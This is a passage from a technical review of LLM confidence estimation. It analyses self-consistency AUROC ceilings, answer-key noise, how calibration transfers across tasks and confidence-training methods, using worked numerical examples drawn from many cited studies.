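Suppose a model guesses at random between yes and no. Ten samples will split evenly only a quarter of the time. On average, the larger group has 6.2 of the ten, so the agreement score averages 62%. With five samples, the number Xiong and colleagues used, it averages 69%. If the model instead picks whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random, ten samples are all different 96% of the time, and agreement averages about 10%.

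Lucky guesses lower AUROC, but a high floor alone does not. For example, a model might know the answers to 50 of 100 questions and guess the rest. If the answers are free-form numbers, all 50 guesses are wrong and have low agreement, so the AUROC is 1. If the questions are yes/no, 25 of the guesses are right. The 50 known answers outscore the 25 wrong ones almost every time, but the 25 lucky answers have the same spread of agreement scores as the wrong ones, so they outscore them only about half the time. The AUROC is then about (50 × 1 + 25 × 0.5)/75 = 0.83.

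*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* turns this into a general ceiling. If a model has accuracy a, and a blind guess succeeds with probability c, the share of questions it really knows is K = (a − c)/(1 − c), and the highest possible AUROC is

K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a.

The formula assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. Gemma-3-12B's agreement score had an AUROC of only 0.605 on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question. But the model's accuracy was 38.6%, so under this assumption more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and its AUROC ceiling was 0.735.

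By the same formula, GPT-3.5's maximum AUROC is about 0.76 on StrategyQA, where its accuracy was 67.9%, and close to 1 on GSM8K. Its agreement scores had AUROCs of 0.608 on StrategyQA and 0.927 on GSM8K. They achieved 41% and 85% of the possible improvement over chance, respectively, so lucky guesses explain a good part of the difference but not all of it.

Lucky guesses explain almost none of the difference between the Math and Non-Math parts of MMLU-Pro in Yoon and colleagues' results. The questions have up to ten options, so blind guesses rarely succeed. Allowing for such guesses, the highest AUROC R1-Distill could reach is 0.985 on Math and 0.970 on Non-Math, a difference of 0.015, while its actual AUROCs differ by 0.188.

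Agreement between a model's samples can predict correctness much better on one benchmark than on another, even when both are hard and technical and neither tests common sense. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs by 53 participants in a graduate computing course, who drew 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond and from the AIME, which has integer answers. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right was higher on the AIME in all six combinations of model and prompt. For GPT-4.1-mini with one of the prompts, the correlation was 0.59 on the AIME and 0.30 on GPQA, which convert to AUROCs of roughly 0.87 and 0.67 if ties are ignored. Answer format may explain the gap, but the two sets also differ in subject, so Ding's results don't isolate the effect of format.

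### Slips and false beliefs

Resampling exposes slips, such as writing 36 − 20 = 14, because they vary between samples, but it doesn't expose false beliefs, which tend to recur. If arithmetic errors are mostly slips and commonsense errors are mostly false beliefs, agreement between samples will predict correctness better in arithmetic.

*Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs* (2025) built separate estimators for gaps in knowledge and for errors in carrying out a solution, and the estimator for solution errors predicted errors particularly well on GSM8K. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA results, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. For 28% of the questions, every participant who ran GPT-4.1 got a confidently wrong result.

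Stated confidence also seems to be lower when a wrong answer comes from faulty reasoning than when it comes from a false belief. Kale had two annotators sort 200 wrong answers by cause. Answers that relied on invented facts or misused theorems had the highest average confidence, 76% after answering. Answers with faulty reasoning had the lowest, and those where the model lacked the information were in between. But models invent theorems in mathematics too, so the split between faulty reasoning and false beliefs doesn't exactly match the split between mathematical and commonsense questions.

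Self-consistency may predict correct answers less well as models improve. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* drew eight samples per problem and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. It used Qwen3 models and compared each one with and without long reasoning.

| Qwen3-8B | Answer format | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
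| AIME | integer | 0.141 | 0.263 |
| MATH | open | 0.379 | 0.509 |
| GPQA-Diamond | four options | 0.650 | 0.771 |
| MMLU-Pro | ten options | 0.601 | 0.748 |

If the model had guessed at random among the nine wrong options in MMLU-Pro, two wrong answers to the same question would have matched 11% of the time. They matched more often than that, so most of its errors there were not random guesses. Wrong answers to open mathematics problems matched less often than those in MMLU-Pro, as the explanation predicts. But with reasoning on, two wrong answers to a MATH problem were the same about half the time. A plausible reason is that reasoning lets the model catch its occasional slips, so the errors that remain are the ones it makes every time.

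Agreement also became a slightly worse predictor when reasoning was turned on. Its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the four other sets together. Agreement's large advantage on GSM8K with GPT-3.5 may therefore overstate its value for current reasoning models.

### Steps that can be checked

Scores that depend on checking should work better on arithmetic than on commonsense questions. Anyone can check 36 − 20 by redoing the subtraction. Checking a claim that damp wood conducts electricity requires knowledge about wood, and a model that got the claim wrong the first time may make the same mistake when checking it.

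A simple test is whether stated confidence improves more in mathematics than in other subjects once the model can see its answer. Kale also asked the model for its confidence before it tried each question. Claude's AUROC rose from 0.500 before answering to 0.791 afterwards in mathematics, but only from 0.656 to 0.703 in trivia. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), with 1,800 questions per subject, also found the largest improvements in mathematics. However, GPT-5.4 improved by about as much in trivia (0.039) as in mathematics (0.032). On logic puzzles, Claude's AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695 and its ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472, even though a logical deduction should be about as easy to check as a subtraction.

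The scores for single steps fit the explanation better. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, a process reward model detected invalid steps far more reliably on GSM8K than on StrategyQA. The model was trained on mathematics, though, which may account for the difference.

Another possibility is that checking steps is less useful outside arithmetic because good answers there don't depend on good steps. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) provide a small test in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, where they judged by hand 50 Llama-3.1-8B traces from each of six question sets.

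| Question set | Type | Wrong traces | Wrong traces with a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | arithmetic | 9 | 1 |
| AQuA | algebra | 25 | 1 |
| WinoGrande | commonsense | 15 | 1 |
| SocialIQA | commonsense | 10 | 0 |
| ProofWriter | logic | 36 | 7 |
| ProntoQA | logic | 23 | 17 |

Wrong traces almost never led to right answers on the arithmetic or commonsense benchmarks; only the logic sets had many such cases. A perfect judge of traces would therefore have predicted correct answers about equally well on GSM8K and SocialIQA. This suggests that prediction is harder outside arithmetic because the steps are harder to judge, not because they are less closely linked to the answers. However, the samples are small, and a commonsense trace may be too short to judge without also judging its conclusion.

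Li and colleagues also found that commonsense traces add less information beyond the question than mathematical traces do. They measured how much more predictable a trace becomes when the model is given the question, and the effect was largest for commonsense sets and smallest for mathematics. On GSM8K, later parts of the trace influenced the answer more than earlier parts, while on ECQA, a version of CommonsenseQA with explanations, the influence stayed about the same throughout. A score computed from a trace that mostly restates the question can draw on less new information.

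### Disputed answer keys

Errors in the answer key make a score look less predictive than it is. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 yes/no questions right, and its score perfectly separates those answers from the other 20. If 10% of the key is wrong at random, eight right answers count as errors and two wrong answers count as correct. The measured AUROC falls from 1 to 0.83.

An error rate of 2% in the answer key, the upper estimate for GSM8K, lowers the AUROC less. GSM8K's answers are open-ended numbers, so a faulty key marks right answers as errors but almost never the reverse, and the AUROC in the same example would be 0.96. Disputed labels could therefore account for a noticeable part of the difference between GSM8K and StrategyQA. People scored 87% on StrategyQA, but the disputable share of its key is probably well below 13%, because people also make mistakes and lack facts. Neither Xiong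 and colleagues nor Kale reports results with doubtful questions removed.

Errors in the answer key matter more for strong models. If a model really solves 98% of GSM8K and 2% of the key is wrong, about half of the model's answers marked wrong are actually right. Even a score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would then have an AUROC of only 0.75.

### Easy and hard questions

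Li and colleagues sorted questions into five levels of difficulty by sampling ten answers to each without a trace. Most mathematics problems were in the harder levels and most commonsense questions in the easier ones. This difference in difficulty is enough to explain the poor calibration on GSM8K in 2023, because confidence stayed around 90% on all of the sets while accuracy without a trace was much lower on GSM8K. It also explains why the order of the sets changed when GPT-3.5 wrote a trace, since traces helped most with the difficult problems.

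Difficulty can change ECE more than the type of task does. Kale compared English trivia with 201 questions about local events in an Indian state, written in Marathi by native speakers. Claude's confidence after answering had an ECE of 0.077 on the English trivia and 0.255 on the local questions. Both sets test factual recall, but the difference between them is several times the difference between trivia and mathematics. Translating the English trivia into Marathi raised Claude's ECE by only 0.045, so language explains little of the difference between the two sets. Kale notes that the sets also differ in other ways, so the rest can't be attributed to local knowledge alone.

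AUROC depends more on how widely difficulty varies within a set, because a score that only detects which questions are hard can still have a high AUROC, as in the earlier two-question example. Trace length behaves like such a score. Across the eight models in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open mathematics problems and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice sets. The paper attributes the difference to format, because harder mathematics problems lead to much longer responses, while multiple-choice responses hardly vary in length.

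Some of arithmetic's advantage in AUROC may therefore reflect the choice of problems rather than better error detection. Comparing right and wrong responses to the same question would test this, but Xiong and colleagues, Yoon and colleagues, and Kale all pool their questions. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), which covers both mathematics and common sense, found that the usual pooled measures are poor predictors of how useful a score is for choosing among answers to one question.

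### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The two best-supported explanations are that lucky guesses account for much of the low AUROC on yes/no questions and that differences in accuracy account for most of the differences in ECE. Lucky guesses do not explain the gap between mathematics and other subjects on MMLU-Pro. Easier checking, a wider range of difficulty, and the warning a model gets when its answer is not among the listed options could all contribute to that gap, but no study has separated their effects.

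A fairer comparison would start with two sets that share a format, such as AQuA and CommonsenseQA. Both have five options per question, so lucky guesses are equally likely when accuracy is the same. In algebra, an answer that is missing from the options signals a mistake. Researchers would have to remove this clue, for example by using the model's own common wrong answers as the incorrect options. They would then select questions so that the model's success rates have the same distribution in both sets, which would match both accuracy and the mix of easy and hard questions.

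The same model should answer both sets of questions with the same prompt and enough tokens to finish its reasoning. Several people should check the answer key before the test and drop questions on which they disagree. Researchers should draw many responses per question so they can report AUROC within questions as well as across them. They should also include trace length as a baseline. They should report ECE separately, with mean confidence and accuracy, because ECE alone doesn't show which of the two changed.

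The hardest condition to meet is having enough errors. *DirEAG* (2026), which combines stated confidences on GSM8K, SVAMP and a harder version of GSM8K, used mid-sized open models because the strongest ones may make too few mistakes on standard arithmetic. The earlier rule of thumb requires 100 errors. A model that misses 3% of problems would need about 3,300 problems to make that many, and the GSM8K test set has fewer than half that number. A comparison using current models would need much harder arithmetic, along with commonsense questions that are equally hard but don't test specialist knowledge.

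## Whether calibration carries over to a new task

Suppose a user fits a map on a model's arithmetic answers and finds that those scoring 0.9 are right 95% of the time. On commonsense questions, the model's answers with the same score are right only 70% of the time. Accepting them unchecked therefore lets through 30 errors per hundred answers instead of 5. If a check costs $2 and an uncaught error costs $40, as in the earlier example, the average cost of skipping the check rises from $2 to $12 per answer.

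To tell what went wrong, we need to know how often answers with other scores are correct, as well as the 70%. The table adds a lower score and compares two possible results on the commonsense questions, with 100 answers at each score.

| | Arithmetic | Commonsense, scale shift | Commonsense, ranking failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a score of 0.9 | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy at a score of 0.6 | 60% | 30% | 70% |
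| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| ECE with the arithmetic map | 0 | 0.275 | 0.175 |
| ECE after refitting on the new task | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a scale shift, higher-scoring answers are still right more often, but each score corresponds to a different probability than before. Refitting the map on labelled commonsense answers gives probabilities of 70% and 30%, so the user can again tell safer answers from riskier ones. In a ranking failure, the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, and refitting assigns 70% to every answer, as with the earlier score A. ECE can't be used to tell the two cases apart, because it is lower for the ranking failure before refitting and 0 for both afterwards.

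### What new labels can repair

A change in the model's accuracy alone can change the probability that an answer with a given score is right. Suppose right answers and wrong answers each keep the same distribution of scores on the new task. AUROC then stays the same, but the odds of being right change by the same factor at every score. If overall accuracy falls from 90% (odds of 9 to 1) to 75% (3 to 1), the odds at every score fall to a third of what they were. At a score where 95% of answers used to be right (19 to 1), 86% now are (6.3 to 1). In this simple case, the user only has to estimate accuracy on the new task to recalibrate the scores.

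If the shift between tasks varies along the score scale, a new calibration map is needed, but fitting one often takes few labels. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found that isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 labelled answers on school mathematics problems. Reusing an old map was less reliable. Maps fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on a harder version of it, but maps fitted on the harder version generally made calibration worse on GSM8K.

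Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, trained a small neural network to turn a single score into a probability. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, it cut the ECE of the response's probability from 0.637 to 0.055, while AUROC hardly moved, from 0.738 to 0.736. They also prove a limit on what any score can do:

|AUROC − ½| ≤ √(I / (2p(1 − p))),

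where p is the model's accuracy and I is the mutual information, which measures how much the score reveals about whether the answer is right. If I is 0, AUROC must be 0.5. A map of the score can't add information, so no number of labels will help. The user needs a different score.

A reversed ranking still contains information. On PopQA, one score that Srey and colleagues computed from Gemma-2-9B's internal states had an AUROC of 0.175, so wrong answers usually scored higher than right ones. Their network learned to reverse the scale, which raised the AUROC to 0.822. Isotonic regression that treats higher scores as better can't do this.

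### GPT-3 on unfamiliar arithmetic

In an early test of transfer, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*) wrote 21 kinds of arithmetic task and trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on those that used only addition and subtraction. Each of about 10,000 training examples contained a question, GPT-3's answer and a target confidence, which was GPT-3's accuracy on questions of that kind. Right and wrong answers to questions of the same kind therefore had the same target.

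They then tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. Each cell gives the Brier score, then the calibration error, which they computed like ECE but with equal numbers of answers in each bin. The constant is the single confidence value that worked best on the training tasks.

| Confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
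|---|---|---|
| Stated by the trained model | 0.220 / 0.164 | 0.155 / 0.190 |
| Probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 / 0.337 | 0.104 / 0.094 |
| Constant | 0.341 / 0.311 | 0.153 / 0.085 |

GPT-3 was much more accurate on the questions with several right answers than on the training tasks (median accuracy 65% against 21%), and its stated confidence was too low. The constant baseline's two figures imply an average accuracy of about 58%, and stating 58% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.244. The trained model scored better, at 0.220, so its confidence must still have tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

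On multiplication and division, stated confidence was no better than the constant on the Brier score and much worse on calibration, so Lin and colleagues are generous when they write that it generalizes well to both test groups. The problem was probably more with the confidence values than with how they ranked the answers. An average calibration error of 0.19 adds at least 0.19² = 0.036 to the Brier score. Without that error, the score would have been about 0.12 or lower, against 0.146 for the best possible constant. Recalibrating with labels from the new task could therefore have made the stated confidence useful.

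### Transfer among eight agent benchmarks

The most detailed transfer results concern agents, language models that work through a task in several steps and can use tools such as web search. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) summarise the token probabilities of each run in 48 features, such as the confidence in the last step and how much confidence changes between steps. A logistic regression on these features predicts whether the final answer is right. They fitted it on one of eight benchmarks and applied it without refitting to the other seven, using at most 500 tasks from each.

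The full transfer tables don't label their axes, but the values match the main text only if the rows are the benchmarks used for fitting. The selection below is for GPT-4.1. The regression used a reduced set of features in every row except the last. "Direct" means that the researchers fitted the regression on other tasks from the test benchmark.

| Fitted on → tested on | ECE, transferred | ECE, direct | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, direct |
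|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| MATH500 → StrategyQA | 0.095 | 0.055 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| StrategyQA → MATH500 | 0.259 | 0.048 | 0.780 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro → Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| GPQA → StrategyQA | 0.299 | 0.055 | 0.505 | 0.665 |
| SimpleQA → MATH500, all 48 features | 0.093 | 0.060 | 0.473 | 0.788 |

A regression fitted on MMLU-Pro and applied to Humanity's Last Exam separated right from wrong answers as well as one fitted directly on Humanity's Last Exam (AUROC was the same), but its ECE was 16 times as high. Judging from the Brier scores, GPT-4.1 got about 85% of MMLU-Pro right and only about 10% of Humanity's Last Exam, so the confidence carried over from the easier benchmark was far too high.

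Calibration transferred better from mathematics to common sense than the reverse. The regression fitted on MATH500 worked almost as well on StrategyQA as one fitted there. The regression fitted on StrategyQA kept most of its ranking ability on MATH500, but its ECE rose to 0.259. GPT-4.1's accuracy seems to differ by only about 10 points between the two benchmarks, which is too little to explain that error. The features probably take different values when the agent solves mathematical problems, which made the regression underconfident.

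The transfer from SimpleQA to MATH500 with GPT-4.1 is the most misleading case, because its ECE of 0.093 looks acceptable but its AUROC of 0.473 is no better than chance. GPT-4.1 is right most of the time on both benchmarks, so confidences that are high on average fit both, even if they are high for the wrong answers. With GPT-4o, the same transfer had a poor ECE of 0.263 but a good AUROC of 0.757. Whether a calibrator carries over therefore depends on the model as well as the two tasks.

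The next table counts all 56 pairs for GPT-4.1 with reduced features, comparing transfer with direct fitting.

| | AUROC lower by more than 0.05 | AUROC not lower by more than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE higher by at least 0.1 | 19 pairs | 11 pairs |
| ECE not higher by at least 0.1 | 7 pairs | 19 pairs |

In 11 pairs, ECE was poor even though the ranking was mostly preserved, and in seven, ECE was acceptable even though the ranking was weaker. The exact counts are uncertain because MATH500 probably had only about 40 errors, so an AUROC near 0.5 there has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.09. Still, at least one measure got clearly worse in 37 of the 56 pairs, which doesn't support the paper's claim that the calibrator applies seamlessly to new tasks without retraining.

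Fitting on more varied tasks reduced calibration error. Zhang and colleagues fitted one regression on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants. It had a better ECE than a regression fitted directly on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but a worse AUROC (0.647 against 0.686) and a slightly worse Brier score.

### Confidence trained on mathematics and logic

Developers can also train the model to state its confidence more accurately and hope that the training carries over to new tasks. *Scaling with Confidence* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called C3RL and uses it to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 106,000 problems in mathematics, science and logic. The model states a confidence from 1 to 10 and earns 1 point for a right answer. It gains 0.1 if its confidence is above 5 when it is right or at most 5 when it is wrong, and loses 0.1 otherwise.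 It also gains 0.5 for solving a problem that the untrained model failed ten times out of ten, and loses 0.5 for missing one that the untrained model always solved.

This reward is the same for a confidence of 6 as for 10, so the model learns which side of 5 to choose but not the exact number. The table compares C3RL with RLCR, which rewards both correctness and a good Brier score, and SaySelf, which rewards only the Brier score. Cells with two numbers give AUROC, then ECE.

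| Training | Held-out problems of the training kinds | Olympiad problems | MMLU | CommonsenseQA, AUROC | StrategyQA, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.531 / 0.448 | 0.594 / 0.709 | 0.587 / 0.188 | not reported | not reported |
| SaySelf | 0.807 / 0.075 | 0.799 / 0.071 | 0.731 / 0.129 | 0.721 | 0.331 |
| RLCR | 0.751 / 0.109 | 0.805 / 0.147 | 0.607 / 0.175 | 0.604 | 0.359 |
| C3RL | 0.748 / 0.076 | 0.783 / 0.191 | 0.653 / 0.092 | 0.608 | 0.356 |

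C3RL failed in both ways on new tasks. On olympiad problems, where accuracy fell from 64.4% to 37.5%, the ranking of answers by confidence held up, but ECE more than doubled. On MMLU, ECE stayed low, but AUROC dropped by almost 0.1. C3RL raised AUROC over the untrained model by 0.217 on the kinds of problem used in training, but by only 0.066 on MMLU.

The results on common-sense questions are worse. C3RL's AUROC on CommonsenseQA was 0.608, and its ECE on StrategyQA was 0.356. It got 64.3% of StrategyQA right, so stating complete confidence in every answer would have given almost the same ECE, 0.357. Yang and colleagues conclude that their method's benefits generalize to these datasets, and C3RL did have the highest accuracy and AUROC of the three methods on StrategyQA. However, its confidence there was not usable as a probability.

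SaySelf kept the best ranking on CommonsenseQA and had the lowest ECE on StrategyQA, but it answered only 49.6% of StrategyQA's yes/no questions correctly, which is about chance. Its reward is as high for a wrong answer with no confidence as for a right answer with full confidence, so it does little to train the model to answer correctly.

The Qwen3-8B experiments described earlier, from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, include an independent test of C3RL on the same mathematical and general benchmarks. All training was on mathematics. The last row shows the paper's own fine-tuning step without the reinforcement learning that normally follows. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

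| Training | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 / 0.344 | 0.657 / 0.469 |
| RLCR | 0.824 / 0.145 | 0.694 / 0.312 |
| C3RL | 0.684 / 0.281 | 0.622 / 0.480 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.799 / 0.142 | 0.612 / 0.255 |

Part of RLCR's improvement carried over to the general benchmarks, but C3RL's did not, and C3RL got worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones even in mathematics. Fine-tuning alone almost halved ECE on the general benchmarks but lowered AUROC, so choosing by ECE alone would have favored the model whose confidence scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

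A low ECE on a new task can also be a coincidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which introduced RLCR, describes a model trained only for correctness that stated 85% to 100% confidence on every question set. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it happened to get about 90% of the questions right.

Evidence from factual questions is more encouraging. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that confidence training on mathematics alone clearly improved a model's calibration on SimpleQA, although the model answered very few of the questions correctly. The paper presents this as proof that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. One set of factual questions is too little evidence for that conclusion, but the result is consistent with the partial transfer seen with RLCR and with the small uncertainty heads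 described earlier.

### What "fairly certain" means on different tasks

Models often express confidence in phrases rather than numbers. A phrase could be useful even if people read it differently, as long as the model is right about equally often each time it uses that phrase. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven models and seven question sets, including GSM8K, StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA. They defined a phrase's confidence as the accuracy of the answers containing it. For example, GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" in 31 StrategyQA answers and was right in 20 of them, so the phrase's confidence was 64.5%. With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 79%.

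When they applied these phrase values to new questions from the same set, the average ECE was 0.082. On a different set it rose to 0.177, slightly worse than the 0.166 they got by asking the models for a number.

Both kinds of failure contributed. The scale shifted, in that a phrase's accuracy tended to rise and fall with the model's accuracy on the whole set (the average correlation was 0.76). But the order of the phrases also changed. The average rank correlation between two sets was only 0.21, so a phrase that marked a model's more accurate answers on one task often didn't on the next. Chance may reorder rare phrases, but the correlation was still 0.21 when Liu and colleagues counted only phrases that a model had used at least 100 times. More accurate models tended to be more consistent, though the highest rank correlation, for Qwen2.5-32B, was only 0.37.

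### Moving a threshold to a new task

Anyone who sets a threshold on one task should test it on labelled answers from a new task before using it there. A small sample is enough to detect a large shift. Suppose a user checks 50 commonsense answers that pass the old threshold of 0.9. The sample will contain at most seven errors more than 99% of the time if true accuracy is still 95%, and at least eight errors about 99% of the time if it is only 70%. Detecting smaller shifts takes more labels, because three errors in 50 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 84% to 98%.

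The user also needs to label some answers below the threshold to check whether accuracy is still higher above it. With 50 answers on each side, the difference between the two accuracies has a standard error of about 9 points. That is small enough to distinguish the scale shift in the first table, where the accuracies are 70% and 30%, from the ranking failure, where both are 70%.

If the ranking held, the user can refit the map or move the threshold, but this may not restore the old accuracy. In the scale-shift example, even the answers with the higher score are right only 70% of the time, so no threshold gives 95%. A user who needs 95% has to check every answer or find a better model. If the ranking failed, moving the threshold changes how many answers pass but not how accurate they are. The user then needs another score, such as agreement between samples, and has to test it on the new task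 too.

A system that handles several tasks needs a separate threshold for each. If half of the answers that pass a shared threshold are arithmetic answers with 95% accuracy and half are commonsense answers with 70% accuracy, the combined accuracy is 82.5%. If users then ask more commonsense questions, and commonsense answers rise to 80% of those that pass, the combined accuracy falls to 75%, even though the model and the score haven't changed.
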